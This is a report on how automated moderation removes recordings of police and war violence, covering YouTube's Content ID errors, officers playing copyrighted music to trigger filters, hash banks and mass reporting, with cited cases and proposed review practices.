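Automatic matching is usually reliable for a pop hit, because a phone playing "Blank Space" reproduces the recording the label supplied. It is less reliable for classical music, since two good orchestras playing the same score sound much alike. According to EFF, musicians who film themselves playing public-domain works get many matches with commercial recordings, even though the video plainly shows a different performer. A reviewer can usually settle this by playing the two passages side by side and comparing tempo, key and instruments.

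Ownership is harder to check from the match itself, because a fingerprint contains no evidence of who owns the recording. YouTube tells partners to register only works they have rights to. The software compares every upload with each reference file, so one bad file can cause thousands of wrong claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* describes a federal indictment of two men accused of collecting millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as rights holders. YouTube has a team that reviews reference files for such problems.

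A claimant can also be honest but hold no copyright in the country concerned. The German music professor Kaiser uploaded a talk about one of his projects, with a 1962 recording of a 17th-century piece in the background, and received a claim within three minutes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* explains that the recording was already free to use under German law. Kaiser opened a second account to see whether this would happen again, and soon received claims on copyright-free recordings of Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

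The same weakness can affect the bystander's footage. Suppose a television station shows the arrest video on its evening news and then submits the whole programme as a reference file. Content ID would match the programme with the bystander's upload and apply the station's policy to it. YouTube's rules forbid partners to register material they don't own, but someone at the station would have to remember to cut out the clip. A reviewer can compare dates, as with a written notice, because YouTube's records show that the bystander uploaded the video before the broadcast.

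Whether a use is permitted depends on facts that are in neither the upload nor the reference file it matched. The uploader may have paid for a licence, and EFF reports that licensed music still triggers claims. The use may also be lawful without a licence. In January 2020 New York University's law school posted a panel discussion in which two expert witnesses played parts of songs to show how courts compare them, and Content ID flagged it. The school's copyright specialists were sure the video was lawful, but they couldn't work out whether the school might lose its channel if it contested the claims to the end. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) concludes that recognition filters cannot yet meaningfully account for copyright exceptions.

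When a recording of an event has music in the background, the software has usually identified the song correctly and the label owns it, so the only real issue is whether the use is permitted. A reviewer who checks only whether the match is accurate will therefore uphold a claim against nearly every such recording.

### An audit from outside

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID without relying on YouTube's figures. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode, so that only the system would examine them, and recorded which ones drew claims. According to their 2025 abstract, Content ID claimed 45% of the material that should have been free of claims and missed 45% of the material it should have claimed.

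The audit describes the technology as advanced and mostly blames the institution around it. "Copyright trolls", who claim works they have no right to, caused the wrong claims. The system also ignored differences in copyright between countries, as Kaiser had found, and protected major labels' music better than that of independent labels. The abstract attributes these imbalances primarily to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. The audit suggests that better fingerprints would not fix most of the problem, because a perfect match with a troll's reference file still produces a wrongful claim.

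The audit's 45% figure is the share of videos without protected music that Content ID wrongly claimed, not the share of all claims that were wrong. Suppose 1,000 uploaded videos include 900 with protected music. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim 495 of those 900 and 45 of the other 100, so about 8% of its claims would be wrong. If only 500 of the videos contained protected music, 45% of its claims would be wrong. Nobody outside YouTube knows the real proportion. YouTube reports that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims, but this doesn't establish how many are wrong, since an uploader may accept a wrong claim to avoid trouble.

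The audit is more relevant to some recordings of events than to others. If a label or a troll claims a 19th-century march that a band plays at a military parade, a reviewer has good reason to doubt the claim, because the march itself is long out of copyright and the audit found many wrong claims from trolls. There is less reason to doubt a claim on a current hit that a sergeant plays on his phone, because the recording is modern and its owner is well known. The abstract reports no test of songs partly drowned out by traffic and speech, and its error rates don't measure how often Content ID blocks a use that a court would call fair.

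### Police who play music

Before police officers became known for exploiting this weakness, people already expected it to be misused. Lamstein's *Swifties or Swift Suppression?* (2024) cites a 2019 proposal that protesters play copyrighted music at Nazi rallies to keep videos of the rallies off YouTube. In 2020 two researchers at Lumen noticed that platforms were repeatedly removing videos of Black Lives Matter protests because of music in them, and warned that police could use this on purpose. Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction from Lumen Database researchers cited by Vice* quotes them as saying that anyone who wanted to suppress videos of an event need only make sure that recognisable music was playing there.

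In February 2021 Sennett Devermont, an activist with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, livestreamed his visit to the Beverly Hills police station to request body-camera footage. When Sergeant Billy Fair realised he was being streamed, he stopped answering questions, took out his phone and played Sublime's "Santeria". He stayed silent for nearly a minute, according to Vice's *Is This Beverly Hills Cop Playing Sublime's 'Santeria' to Avoid Being Live-Streamed?* (2021). He did it again outside that afternoon. Another officer had played the Beatles during an earlier stream. Fair never said that he wanted to set off a filter, but Engadget's *LA cops tried using Instagram's copyright filter to stop someone from filming* quotes his reason for keeping his body camera off: "I just never know if I'm going to be that one bad clip".

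A few months later, a sergeant in Alameda County was more explicit. Activists had gathered outside an Oakland courthouse for a hearing in the case of a policeman charged with killing Steven Taylor. The sergeant asked them to move a banner, saw that they were filming and played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space". NBC Bay Area reported that he told them they could record as much as they liked, but he knew that "it can't be posted to YouTube".

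The officer was wrong to think that playing a Taylor Swift song would keep the video off YouTube. It was still there when NBC asked about it two days after the encounter, and Engadget's *Cop tried to use a Taylor Swift song* reported 300,000 views there and almost 800,000 on Twitter. A YouTube spokesperson told NBC that the music has to be loud enough to register and that labels set their own policies. In Beverly Hills, Devermont reposted a longer clip with the music still in it.

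Both police forces disowned the tactic, and Alameda County's later banned it, according to Techdirt's *Officer Claims Sheriff's Office Told Him To Play Copyrighted Music*. The same article describes an officer in LaSalle County, Illinois, who played Blake Shelton's music at a woman filming him and wrote in his report, "As I was recently advised, I then turned on some music." The sheriff's office declined to comment, so it isn't publicly known who advised him. Techdirt noted in 2021 that the tactic had not yet worked for anyone.

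The known police cases show that the tactic often fails, but they can't establish how often it succeeds. Journalists learn of these incidents mostly because the video is online, and a video that a filter stops at upload has few viewers who might alert them. Music playing by chance has kept recordings off the internet. Lamstein cites a 2020 interview with protesters that a copyright block stopped because Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" was playing nearby.

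The well-documented police cases date from 2021. In a more recent case, the person filming played the music. Sam O'Hara filmed himself following National Guard troops around Washington, D.C., while playing "The Imperial March", Darth Vader's theme from the Star Wars films. Police arrested him, and he sued. *Man Arrested For Playing Darth Vader's Theme Music At National Guard Troops* (Cushing, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the case had ended in a settlement. According to the lawsuit, millions of people had watched the videos on TikTok. So famous film music that is audible throughout a protest video does not necessarily keep it offline.

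Police1's *Appeals court covering, N.Y., N.J., Conn. rules First Amendment applies to recording* (2026) reports an appeals court's ruling that the right to free speech covers recording police in public. The ruling restrains the police but doesn't require YouTube to host the recordings.

### Uploads, live streams and muted clips

The Alameda video ran for two minutes and 55 seconds, according to York University's *Filling Blank Space*. If somebody uploaded it to YouTube today in a vertical or square format, the rule on Shorts would block it as soon as Swift's label had an active claim. That rule dates from October 2024, so the video's survival in 2021 is poor evidence about a similar clip now. YouTube advises people who don't want a Short to use a wider picture, such as 16:9. An uploader can add blank bars at the sides of a vertical video without changing what it shows, and whether the video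 stays up then depends on the label's own policy. The automatic block also doesn't apply to Shorts of less than a minute, but cutting the recording that far may remove the context.

Live streams leave less time to react. According to YouTube's *Copyright issues with live streams*, the company scans all of them. A streamer first gets a warning to stop using the matched material. If the music continues, YouTube may replace the stream with a still image and then interrupt or end it. Someone who chose a song for a gaming stream can turn it off, but someone filming an officer who is playing music on a phone can comply only by walking away or ending the stream. A later dispute might restore access to live streaming, but it can't bring back the audience that would have watched the encounter as it happened. The filmer should therefore also save a recording on their own phone, where the platform can't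 interrupt it.

Instagram told Vice that its restrictions depend on how much of a video contains recorded music, how many songs it includes and how long each one lasts. One song in a long stream should therefore pass, but the same song is more likely to trigger a restriction if someone later cuts the stream down to its important part. A minute of music takes up a tenth of a ten-minute recording but two-thirds of a ninety-second excerpt.

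Muting keeps the picture but can remove the most important evidence. In the Alameda video the music starts at 0:31, and the sergeant explains at 0:53 why he is playing it. Muting the matched passage would also remove his explanation, so viewers would see an officer holding up a phone and have to rely on the activists' account of what he said. Using YouTube's editing tool to remove only the song is far better if it works. The uploader should listen to the result before publishing, say in the description that the sound has been edited, and keep the original.

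Muting a video matters less when an editor added the song afterwards than when a bystander's phone recorded speech and music together, because muting the bystander's video could remove the whole conversation. In 2025, for example, the Department of Homeland Security set footage of immigration raids to Jay-Z's "Public Service Announcement". 404 Media's *ICE Propaganda Video That Used Jay-Z Song Hit With Copyright Takedown* reports that X disabled the video after a copyright complaint. mxdwn's *ICE Recruitment Video Hit With Copyright Strike After Using Jay-Z Song* (2025) found it still on Instagram and Facebook without the song.

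### Whether advertising keeps recordings visible

The best defence of Content ID is that rights holders rarely want videos taken down. According to Google, they chose to monetise over 90% of claims in the second half of 2023, which leaves the videos on the site, and YouTube reported a similar share for 2025. If every match had gone to a lawyer as a possible infringement, far more recordings with music in them would probably have disappeared. The defence is a good one for a horizontal video of a protest that passes a shop with its radio on, because the uploader loses only some advertising money.

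The 90% figure for claims that lead to advertising is an average over everything rights holders match, so it is weaker evidence that a video will stay up when someone wants it gone. An officer who wants to block a recording needs only one song whose owner blocks. EFF points out that creators openly discuss which labels block and which take the money, so police could find out too. Even at 90%, up to 220 million of the 2.2 billion claims in 2024 would have led to blocking or tracking rather than advertising.

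A label that chooses to run ads on a matched video can also change that decision later. YouTube warns that rights holders can change their policies or send a takedown notice, which changes the video's status. Tubefilter's *The current reality of rights management and Content ID on YouTube*, an opinion piece in the trade press, argues that owners earn less from Shorts and are turning from advertising to enforcement. It gives no figures for the shift, but the economic reasoning is plausible.

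YouTube accepted this trade-off in 2019, when it barred labels from using its manual claiming tool to monetise "very short or unintentional uses of music", according to its *Updates to our manual Content ID claiming policies*. Some labels had been searching by hand for very short clips and taking all of a video's revenue. Labels could still block the same videos, and the rule didn't cover automatic matches, which make up the vast majority of claims. YouTube acknowledged that more videos might be blocked as a result. Creators who lived off advertising had reason to welcome the change. But it could do great harm to someone who films an arrest and cares only that people see it, because a label that would have harmlessly taken the revenue might block the video instead.

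### Deciding about incidental music

Incidental music is music that a recording picks up because it was playing at the scene. The person filming did not add it and usually could not have avoided it. A fingerprint match does not show whether music was incidental or chosen. The Alameda activists had no say in the choice of "Blank Space". O'Hara chose "The Imperial March" to comment on the soldiers he was filming, which gives him a different kind of fair-use argument. The Department of Homeland Security chose a Jay-Z song to make a promotional video more exciting, and could have licensed another one.

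The legal case for leaving the Alameda video up is strong. Its purpose is to document an official's conduct, the song is there only because the official played it, and nobody would listen to a hit played on a sergeant's phone instead of buying or streaming it. Lamstein argues that recordings of police generally make compelling fair uses. He also explains that an officer who uses this tactic does not infringe copyright by playing the song, but the bystander who posts the video may. Courts weigh the fair use defence case by case, so an uploader without a lawyer may not want to rely on it.

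A reviewer at a platform or a record label can tell from the recording when an officer is playing music deliberately. The music tends to start just after the officer notices the camera, and its source is often visible. The officer may turn up the volume, hold the phone towards the lens or stop answering questions. An innocent explanation is less likely if the same officer does this repeatedly, as in Beverly Hills. But the reviewer needn't prove a motive, because a song from a passing car has the same effect on the recording and deserves the same treatment.

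The reviewer then has four options:

- **Leave it up.** Release the claim and publish the recording as it is. This should be the default when the music is incidental and the recording shows an official at work, because the label loses almost nothing.
- **Monetise.** Viewers still see and hear everything, so this is an acceptable fallback if the label insists on its claim. On YouTube it fails for Shorts of one to three minutes, which the claim blocks anyway. The uploader may also object to advertisements around a video of someone's injury or death.
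- **Mute.** Remove the song alone if the software can do that cleanly. Silence the whole passage only if nobody says anything important in it, which a person has to check by listening.
- **Block.** Keep this for recordings that people would watch mainly for the music, such as a film of a concert in which a police officer happens to appear. If only one country's rights holder objects, a block in that country is enough.

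YouTube leaves the initial choice among these options to the rights holder, and no person looks at the video before the policy takes effect. When only the sound matches and people are speaking over it, the platform could instead have someone watch the video before blocking it. That would still cover a great many videos, including any vlog with a café playlist in the background. Limiting the check to recordings that show police, soldiers or a public protest would reduce the number, and software that recognises uniforms could do the sorting. A label would lose very little if its song stayed in such a video for an extra day, while the recording may matter most on the day it appears.

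## Judging removals for violence, extremism or mass reports

Even if the record label releases its claim on the bystander's arrest video, YouTube may still take the video down under its own content rules because it shows blood on the pavement. In a copyright dispute, the reviewer can usually look up the relevant facts. Here the reviewer has to judge why somebody posted the clip, and often can't tell from the footage alone.

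### How a clip comes up for removal

Most removals for violence or extremism start with a classifier, a program trained on past decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (2025) reports that when an ordinary user reports a post at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a classifier usually scores it first. If the score is high enough, the system removes the post automatically, and if not, a human moderator decides. A company that accepts lower scores for automatic removal will remove more execution videos, but also more footage of bombed hospitals.

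A classifier for graphic violence learns what bodies, blood and explosions look like, and a survivor's film of a massacre may contain all of these. Moderators' decisions then become new training examples, so the classifier learns to repeat mistakes that moderators make often.

Platforms also keep image banks, databases of fingerprints ("hashes") of pictures and videos that reviewers have already ruled on. A bank works much like Content ID, except that the platform's own staff choose the reference files. Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone, and can search old posts as well as new ones. A bank finds only copies of what is already in it, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) points out, so classifiers and users have to find everything new.

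Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which lets companies share fingerprints of "terrorist" material. Its database held more than 300,000 fingerprints in July 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020). EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness warn that smaller companies rely on this database because they can't build their own, so one company's error spreads to many sites. Human Rights Watch adds that any edit to a clip, such as shortening it, gets it past the filter. If so, the filter blocks a witness's unedited original more easily than a propagandist's edited copy.

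A user report needs no evidence and may take only a few taps, but it can lead to removals beyond the reported clip. A moderator who wrongly upholds a report may also add the clip to a bank used to remove other people's copies, and each removal can bring a strike against the account that posted it. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed 6.1 million videos, most of them for reasons other than violence. Software had flagged 93% of the total, and YouTube removed half of those before anyone had watched them, so no viewer could have saved a copy or noticed a mistake.

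### Why identical frames need different decisions

In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher, and its fighters filmed what they did there. Al Jazeera's *Sudanese activist sees his executed uncles in RSF videos from el-Fasher* (2025) reports that Mohammed Zakaria, an activist from the city, learned from the videos that his uncles were dead. Accounts linked to the RSF shared material that glorified violence against civilians, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026).

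For Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, journalists archived dozens of videos that RSF soldiers had filmed and shared on TikTok and Facebook, and used them with satellite images and interviews to document killings. If Zakaria reposted a fighter's clip to name the dead, his copy would match the fighter's frame by frame, so a platform that checked videos against a bank containing either copy would remove both.

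Courts also use videos made by perpetrators. Human Rights Watch reports that the International Criminal Court based its 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. An account that celebrates a militia can therefore contain evidence against it.

The frames don't distinguish these uses, so the reviewer has to look at the caption, uploader and date. Meta's rule on graphic content covers posts that glorify violence or celebrate suffering, and a caption is the most direct evidence of that. A caption that names the victims, place and time suggests documentation. Mockery, a unit's slogan or an appeal to join suggests celebration. But captions can mislead, since a frightened witness may post without one and a propagandist can write a neutral one.

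A caption can also be wrong about what happened. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted an airstrike video on YouTube and described the target as a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo recognised his own home and his brother's in the video. The strike had killed four members of his family. The authentic recording and its false caption helped journalists show that the coalition was killing civilians far more often than it admitted. A reviewer should use a caption to judge what the uploader is doing with a clip, and check separately what the clip shows.

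The uploader's earlier posts help to interpret an ambiguous caption. A local news page or a relative of the dead probably has a different purpose from an account that has posted militia anthems all year. A new account is weak evidence either way, because people in a war zone lose phones and accounts. Removal is more urgent if the recording is recent, because the violence may still be going on. An old clip may be a memorial, or somebody may be passing it off as a new attack, in which case correcting the date may be enough.

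Here is how I would expect these facts to change the decision on a single clip of an execution:

| Who posts it, and how | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| A fighter's account, with a boast or an appeal to join | Remove, and keep a copy for investigators |
| A relative, naming the victim and the place | Leave up behind a warning screen |
| A news outlet, in a report on the killing | Leave up behind a warning screen |
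| An unknown account, with no caption | Warning screen and no recommendations until a person has looked |
| An anonymous account, years later, as a "new" attack | Label or remove for the false date, and leave other copies alone |

### How much footage has disappeared

In April 2020 Human Rights Watch rechecked 5,396 links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that it had cited in its reports since 2007 as support for allegations of abuse. About 11% of the links (619) no longer worked. The sample is useful because researchers had already judged each item worth citing. But it can't show who removed the posts, because users may have deleted some or made them private, and the error messages rarely gave a reason.

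Syrian Archive, a group that saves footage of the Syrian war, had a much larger collection and checked it more often, using a monthly script to test whether the original of each saved post was still online. By June 2020, 361,061 of its 1,748,358 YouTube videos (21%) were gone. So were 12% of its Twitter posts and 14% of the YouTube videos collected by its sister project on Yemen. These counts also include posts that users deleted themselves, and they omit videos that disappeared before the group could save them.

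The change over time is better evidence that software was responsible. Reuters' *Lost memories* (2020) quotes Jeff Deutch, a researcher at Syrian Archive, saying that the rate had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, though the figures he gave, 13% and 20%, are a rise of about half. That is still a big jump in a few months, and in March YouTube had announced that it would let software remove some videos without human review during the pandemic. Syrians are unlikely to have started deleting their own videos in such numbers. In one case YouTube admitted the mistake and restored 17 videos by Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, after the reporters asked about them.

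Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, filmed the bodies of at least 17 civilians near Kyiv. For BBC's *AI* (2023), reporters uploaded four of his videos to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts, which left no doubt about who deleted them. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube put an age limit on the same three and removed them ten minutes later. The reporters could not upload the videos again, and an appeal arguing that they showed war crimes failed.

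The test shows that both platforms could remove authentic footage of a massacre almost at once, but four videos by one man are too few to estimate how often this happens. Dummy accounts have no history, which may have made the platforms more likely to remove the videos. A real witness with a new account would have the same disadvantage.

The Ukraine results are more striking because Meta had tried to prevent such removals. In 2022 the company repeatedly told moderators to leave up graphic images of civilians killed by Russian forces, according to The Intercept (2022), which found no similar instruction for Palestinian victims of Israeli violence. EFF reports that Facebook still temporarily blocked hashtags that April about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and blamed its automatic scanning. By the time of the BBC's test, Meta may have withdrawn the instruction, or software may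 have acted before any moderator could follow it.

More recent counts mostly concern Gaza. La Haine's *Meta y el «plataformicidio» palestino* describes a report by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, and Utrecht University on five years of restrictions on Facebook and Instagram. The report covers 3,520 cases (Arria, *Power & Pushback*, 2026), including suspended accounts, reduced visibility and restrictions on content (The Express Tribune, *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, 2026). Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases on the same platforms in autumn 2023, and Drop Site News notes that 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestine.

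The number of cases makes it hard to dismiss the problem as a few accidents, but they don't show what share of posts was removed, because nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up. The near-total imbalance in the 2023 collection partly depends on who knew to submit cases. Better evidence of bias comes from an audit Meta commissioned in 2022, which found that the company removed too much Arabic content per user compared with Hebrew.

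In October 2025 YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) reports that the videos included an investigation into the killing of a Palestinian American journalist. YouTube said it was complying with American sanctions on organisations that had worked with the International Criminal Court, according to Millet News' *YouTube deletes 700 videos documenting rights violations by Israel*. The closures did not depend on judging individual clips, so better classifiers would not have prevented them.

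I know of no figures for Sudan, Ukraine or Iran in 2025 or 2026 comparable to those from Syrian Archive's monthly checks, but disputes over removals continue. Meta removed graphic videos from Iran that users had posted on Instagram to raise awareness. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on its hardest moderation cases, published its decision on two of these users' appeals (*Graphic Videos From Iran*). Outsiders still can't tell who deleted a post. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right music on TikTok, rechecked its links twice in late 2024 and could record only which posts had gone.

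### A police cartoon in the wrong bank

The Oversight Board has described how one mistake in an image bank spreads. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest, showing three officers beating a figure on the ground and a motto that translates as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed it sixteen months later. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Board found that a human reviewer had wrongly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations.

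The post had been viewed three times, nobody had reported it, and there was no sign that the police or anyone else had asked for its removal, so this was an accident. To prevent such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that bank. This helps when one reviewer is careless, but it helps less when both lack the same knowledge, and anyone who doesn't know the original Colombian crest can easily misread a parody of it.

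The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on violence and incitement. It later accepted that both reasons were wrong. Meanwhile, the bank was removing other people's copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and reviewers sided with them in 210 (98%), but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Board chose the case.

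This would have stopped sooner if the platform had a rule to suspend any banked image once reviewers had decided ten appeals over it and at least five had succeeded. Only five of the 215 appeals failed, so at least five of the first ten must have succeeded, whatever order they came in. The platform would have suspended the image after the tenth decision, and could then have restored every copy, including those of people who never appealed.

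Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more of its teams to adopt such a rule, which it calls an "appeals circuit breaker". It also moves wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks, which protect them from later removal, and some established teams take heavily appealed images out of the banks within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that a later step may correct an earlier one and that separate figures would mislead. The cartoon case weakens that argument, since the later steps corrected 210 posts but did not fix the cause. Meta also barred the Board from publishing how many posts the bank had removed.

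A media-matching bank treats a video of a real beating the same way it treats a cartoon. Wrongly banking the video would probably do more damage, because police violence often reaches the public through many copies of one clip.

### What mass reporting looks like

Atajurt Kazakh Human Rights, a group founded in Kazakhstan, films people who say that their relatives have disappeared in Xinjiang, China. Researchers estimate that the authorities have detained more than a million people there, mainly Uyghurs and other Muslims. China denies abusing them. Atajurt's YouTube channel had nearly 11,000 videos and more than 120 million views by June 2021, according to Reuters' *YouTube takes down Xinjiang videos, forces rights group to seek alternative*.

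That spring, people reported twelve of the videos as harassment and YouTube blocked them. Atajurt appealed all twelve blocks and won some of the appeals. On 15 June YouTube blocked the whole channel. The Diplomat's *Why Atajurt's Brief YouTube Suspension Matters* (2021) reports that the group received no explanation, and that its backups were scattered over devices around Almaty after raids and office moves. The Kazakh authorities had also confiscated equipment, so only YouTube held the whole collection. YouTube restored the channel on 18 June, after Reuters asked about it and supporters complained on Twitter and by email.

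YouTube said the videos broke its rule against publishing personal information because people in them had held up identity cards to prove that they were related to the missing. It asked Atajurt to blur the cards. The group hesitated because it feared that viewers would then doubt the testimony. While the group was copying its videos to another site, YouTube sent automated notices that the videos might promote violent criminal organisations. YouTube later said the notices had nothing to do with the videos' content.

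Atajurt suspected that supporters of the Chinese government were coordinating reports against its videos. It gave Reuters videos from WhatsApp and Telegram that it said showed people how to report the channel. These make an organised campaign likely, but they don't show who ran it. The campaign seems to have found a rule that Atajurt's videos broke, at least as written, which was YouTube's ban on showing personal details. A reviewer can handle such a case by considering the rule's purpose. This one is meant to stop people from exposing others to abuse, and these speakers had chosen to show their own details. Caution was still reasonable, because an identity card can help the police find the speaker's family. The group could have published blurred copies and kept the originals for courts and journalists.

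The platform can see things that Atajurt could not. In the data, a campaign tends to look like this:

- Many reports arrive within hours, often on old videos that few people are watching.
- The reporting accounts opened the video from a direct link, and many left after a few seconds.
- They choose the same ground, even where it hardly fits the video.
- The same accounts have reported other targets together before.

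A sudden burst of reports isn't enough to show coordination, because a shocking clip that spreads quickly also draws many honest reports. Comparing the number of reports with the number of views helps. Two hundred reports on a video with 400,000 views amount to 0.05% of views, but on a video with 2,000 views they amount to 10%, which is rare without some organisation.

Organised reporting can also be legitimate. Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Following Further GPAHE Intervention, Meta Deplatforms Some Identitarian Groups* (2026) describes how the watchdog's reports led Meta to remove white nationalist accounts and YouTube to remove two videos. Ignoring those reports because they were coordinated would have left up material that broke the platforms' rules. Coordination is a reason to send a post to a more experienced reviewer.

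Mass reporting can work even against careful moderators. If each moderator has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a given lawful video, and the platform sends every report to a different moderator, the video has a 95% chance of surviving one report but only about an 8% chance of surviving 50 (0.95^50). The platform can prevent this by reviewing the video once and attaching later reports to that decision, unless someone points out something new. The number of reports can still determine how soon the platform reviews a video, but it should not affect the decision.

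### When a government does the reporting

Governments can order a platform to remove a post under local law, and the platform may then hide it only in that country. They can also report a post for breaking the platform's own rules, as any user can, and a post that breaks those rules is usually removed everywhere. According to Human Rights Watch, many governments and the European police agency Europol have units that make such reports, and uploaders have little chance to appeal.

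Takedown requests from governments and some organisations may look like ordinary reports, but according to Drop Site News, Meta receives them through special channels, gives them priority and almost always has human moderators review them. Meta then uses the moderators' decisions to train its classifiers, so one government's complaints can affect how the software treats posts that the government never complained about.

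Whistleblowers gave Drop Site News internal data on Israel's takedown requests to Meta, and other sources inside the company confirmed that the material was genuine. According to the data, Meta had complied with 94% of the requests since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and removed more than 90,000 posts, in an average of 30 seconds. Almost all the requests cited terrorism or incitement. Each linked to about 15 items on average, and all used the same text without describing any particular post. Only 1.3% concerned users in Israel, whereas 95% of Brazil's requests concerned Brazilian users. The whistleblowers also said that Meta made an exception to its usual practice by removing posts at Israel's request without human review.

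Meta (2025) said that it strongly disagreed with the allegations, especially those of bias among its staff. It said that it does not remove posts just because a government tells it to. It first checks whether a post breaks its own rules, and carries out a legal review and considers human rights only if the post does not.

A high compliance rate alone doesn't prove that Meta obeys without thinking. If a government reported only clear praise for terrorist attacks, Meta should remove nearly everything it reported. The rate has also been steady for years. Israel's state attorney reported that platforms honoured about 90% of more than 14,000 requests in 2018, well before the war in Gaza, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The identical text and the 30 seconds are harder to explain, because a complaint that describes nothing leaves the moderator to find the offence, and nobody can watch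 a two-minute video in 30 seconds. Meta's own account also means that a post judged to break its rules never reaches the legal and human rights review, which makes the quick first decision the most important one.

Israel kept asking Meta to remove posts during the war with Iran. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) describes records of requests against posts that mourned Iran's leader, supported Iran's attacks or showed where its missiles had landed. Some requests cited breaches of Meta's rules but not of Israeli law. Others reused the text about the October 2023 attack. Meta complied in some cases, though it isn't clear on what grounds. A spokesman said the company judges every report by its policies, whoever sends it.

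Of these, posts of missile impacts are the closest to the recordings this report is about. An army can have a real military reason to object to them, because a picture of a crater may help the enemy correct its aim. It can also want to hide damage and casualties from its own public. Israel bars journalists from showing weapon impacts without military approval and, according to The Intercept's source, asked Meta to apply a similar rule to everyone. Meta had refused at the time of the report. A fair test would consider whether the picture reveals a location that isn't already public and whether the attack is still going on. Both reasons for removal weaken within days, so delaying a post would usually serve the army as well as removing it permanently.

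Auditors should check whether a platform records who asked for each removal, even when it removed the post under its own rules. Meta says that it reports enforcement of its rules in one publication and requests under local law in another. If so, a post that a government reported under Meta's rules would count in the same total as spam that a user reported. Platforms could also refuse any request that lacks a reason for each link. Writing the reasons would take a government a minute or two per post, which is reasonable for a worldwide removal.

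### The case for removing first

Speed matters most when a post may cause more violence. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he killed 51 people. Such a stream is partly publicity for the attack, and a platform that waited for a careful review would give the killer his audience. Human Rights Watch has criticized the loss of evidence, but it says companies are right to remove incitement promptly.

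Slow removal has also done great harm. During the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, the security forces used Facebook to spread hatred of them, and more than 740,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Facebook removed hundreds of military-linked pages and accounts only in the second half of 2018. An expert blamed the delay on a shortage of Burmese-speaking moderators and a font that software couldn't read. The company preserved what it took down and in 2020 gave data to UN investigators.

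Some removals are right even when the material is good evidence. Dabanga's *Sudan's 'lion cubs'* describes an investigation by the research group Bellingcat into TikTok videos of RSF child soldiers. One video had more than 1.6 million views before TikTok removed the child's account, following an inquiry from Bellingcat. Investigators need that footage, but a large audience rewards the people who made the child a soldier. Similarly, the Centre for Information Resilience's *Mass detentions, executions, and the glorification of violence* presents findings on El Fasher without most of the graphic footage and links, partly to avoid spreading harmful content.

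These reasons apply much less to a survivor's film of a bombed market. Such a film mainly harms people who see it without wanting to, children, and the families of the dead. A warning screen lets viewers decide whether to watch, and an age limit keeps out most children. Neither does much for the families, so a platform should also blur faces or restrict a clip further if relatives ask. Journalists and investigators can still find a recording that has a warning screen or an age limit.

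Warning screens work well for graphic footage whose purpose isn't yet clear, but not for propaganda, because people who admire a killing will click through. Meta and YouTube both say they can keep war footage of public interest online for adults only. In the BBC's test, YouTube started with an age limit. If it had kept the limit until a person had checked the caption and location, the only downside would have been that adults could watch the videos for a little longer.

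Having people review posts before removal would be expensive, but perhaps less so than platforms imply. Facebook removed 25.5 million posts for graphic violence in the first quarter of 2020. At a minute each, reviewing them all would take 425,000 hours, or about 900 people working full time for the quarter. Large companies can afford that, though they would need reviewers who read the right languages. Software that can read a caption alongside the picture could sort the obvious cases. Small sites can't afford human review, and they are the most likely to rely on a shared database to decide what to remove. They could put a warning screen on matches by default and automatically remove only videos of an attack still in progress or files that reviewers have confirmed as recruitment material.

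## Judging requests to remove alleged deepfakes and intimate images

A warning screen would answer most complaints about the blood in the bystander's arrest video. The officer could still tell YouTube that the video is a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, and that he never pinned anyone to the ground. Someone else could complain that the video shows the driver's body exposed during the search. Platforms have good reason to act fast on both kinds of complaint, because real victims of deepfakes and leaked intimate images file them too. The reviewer has to find out whether the video is a deepfake and who filed the complaint about the driver's body.

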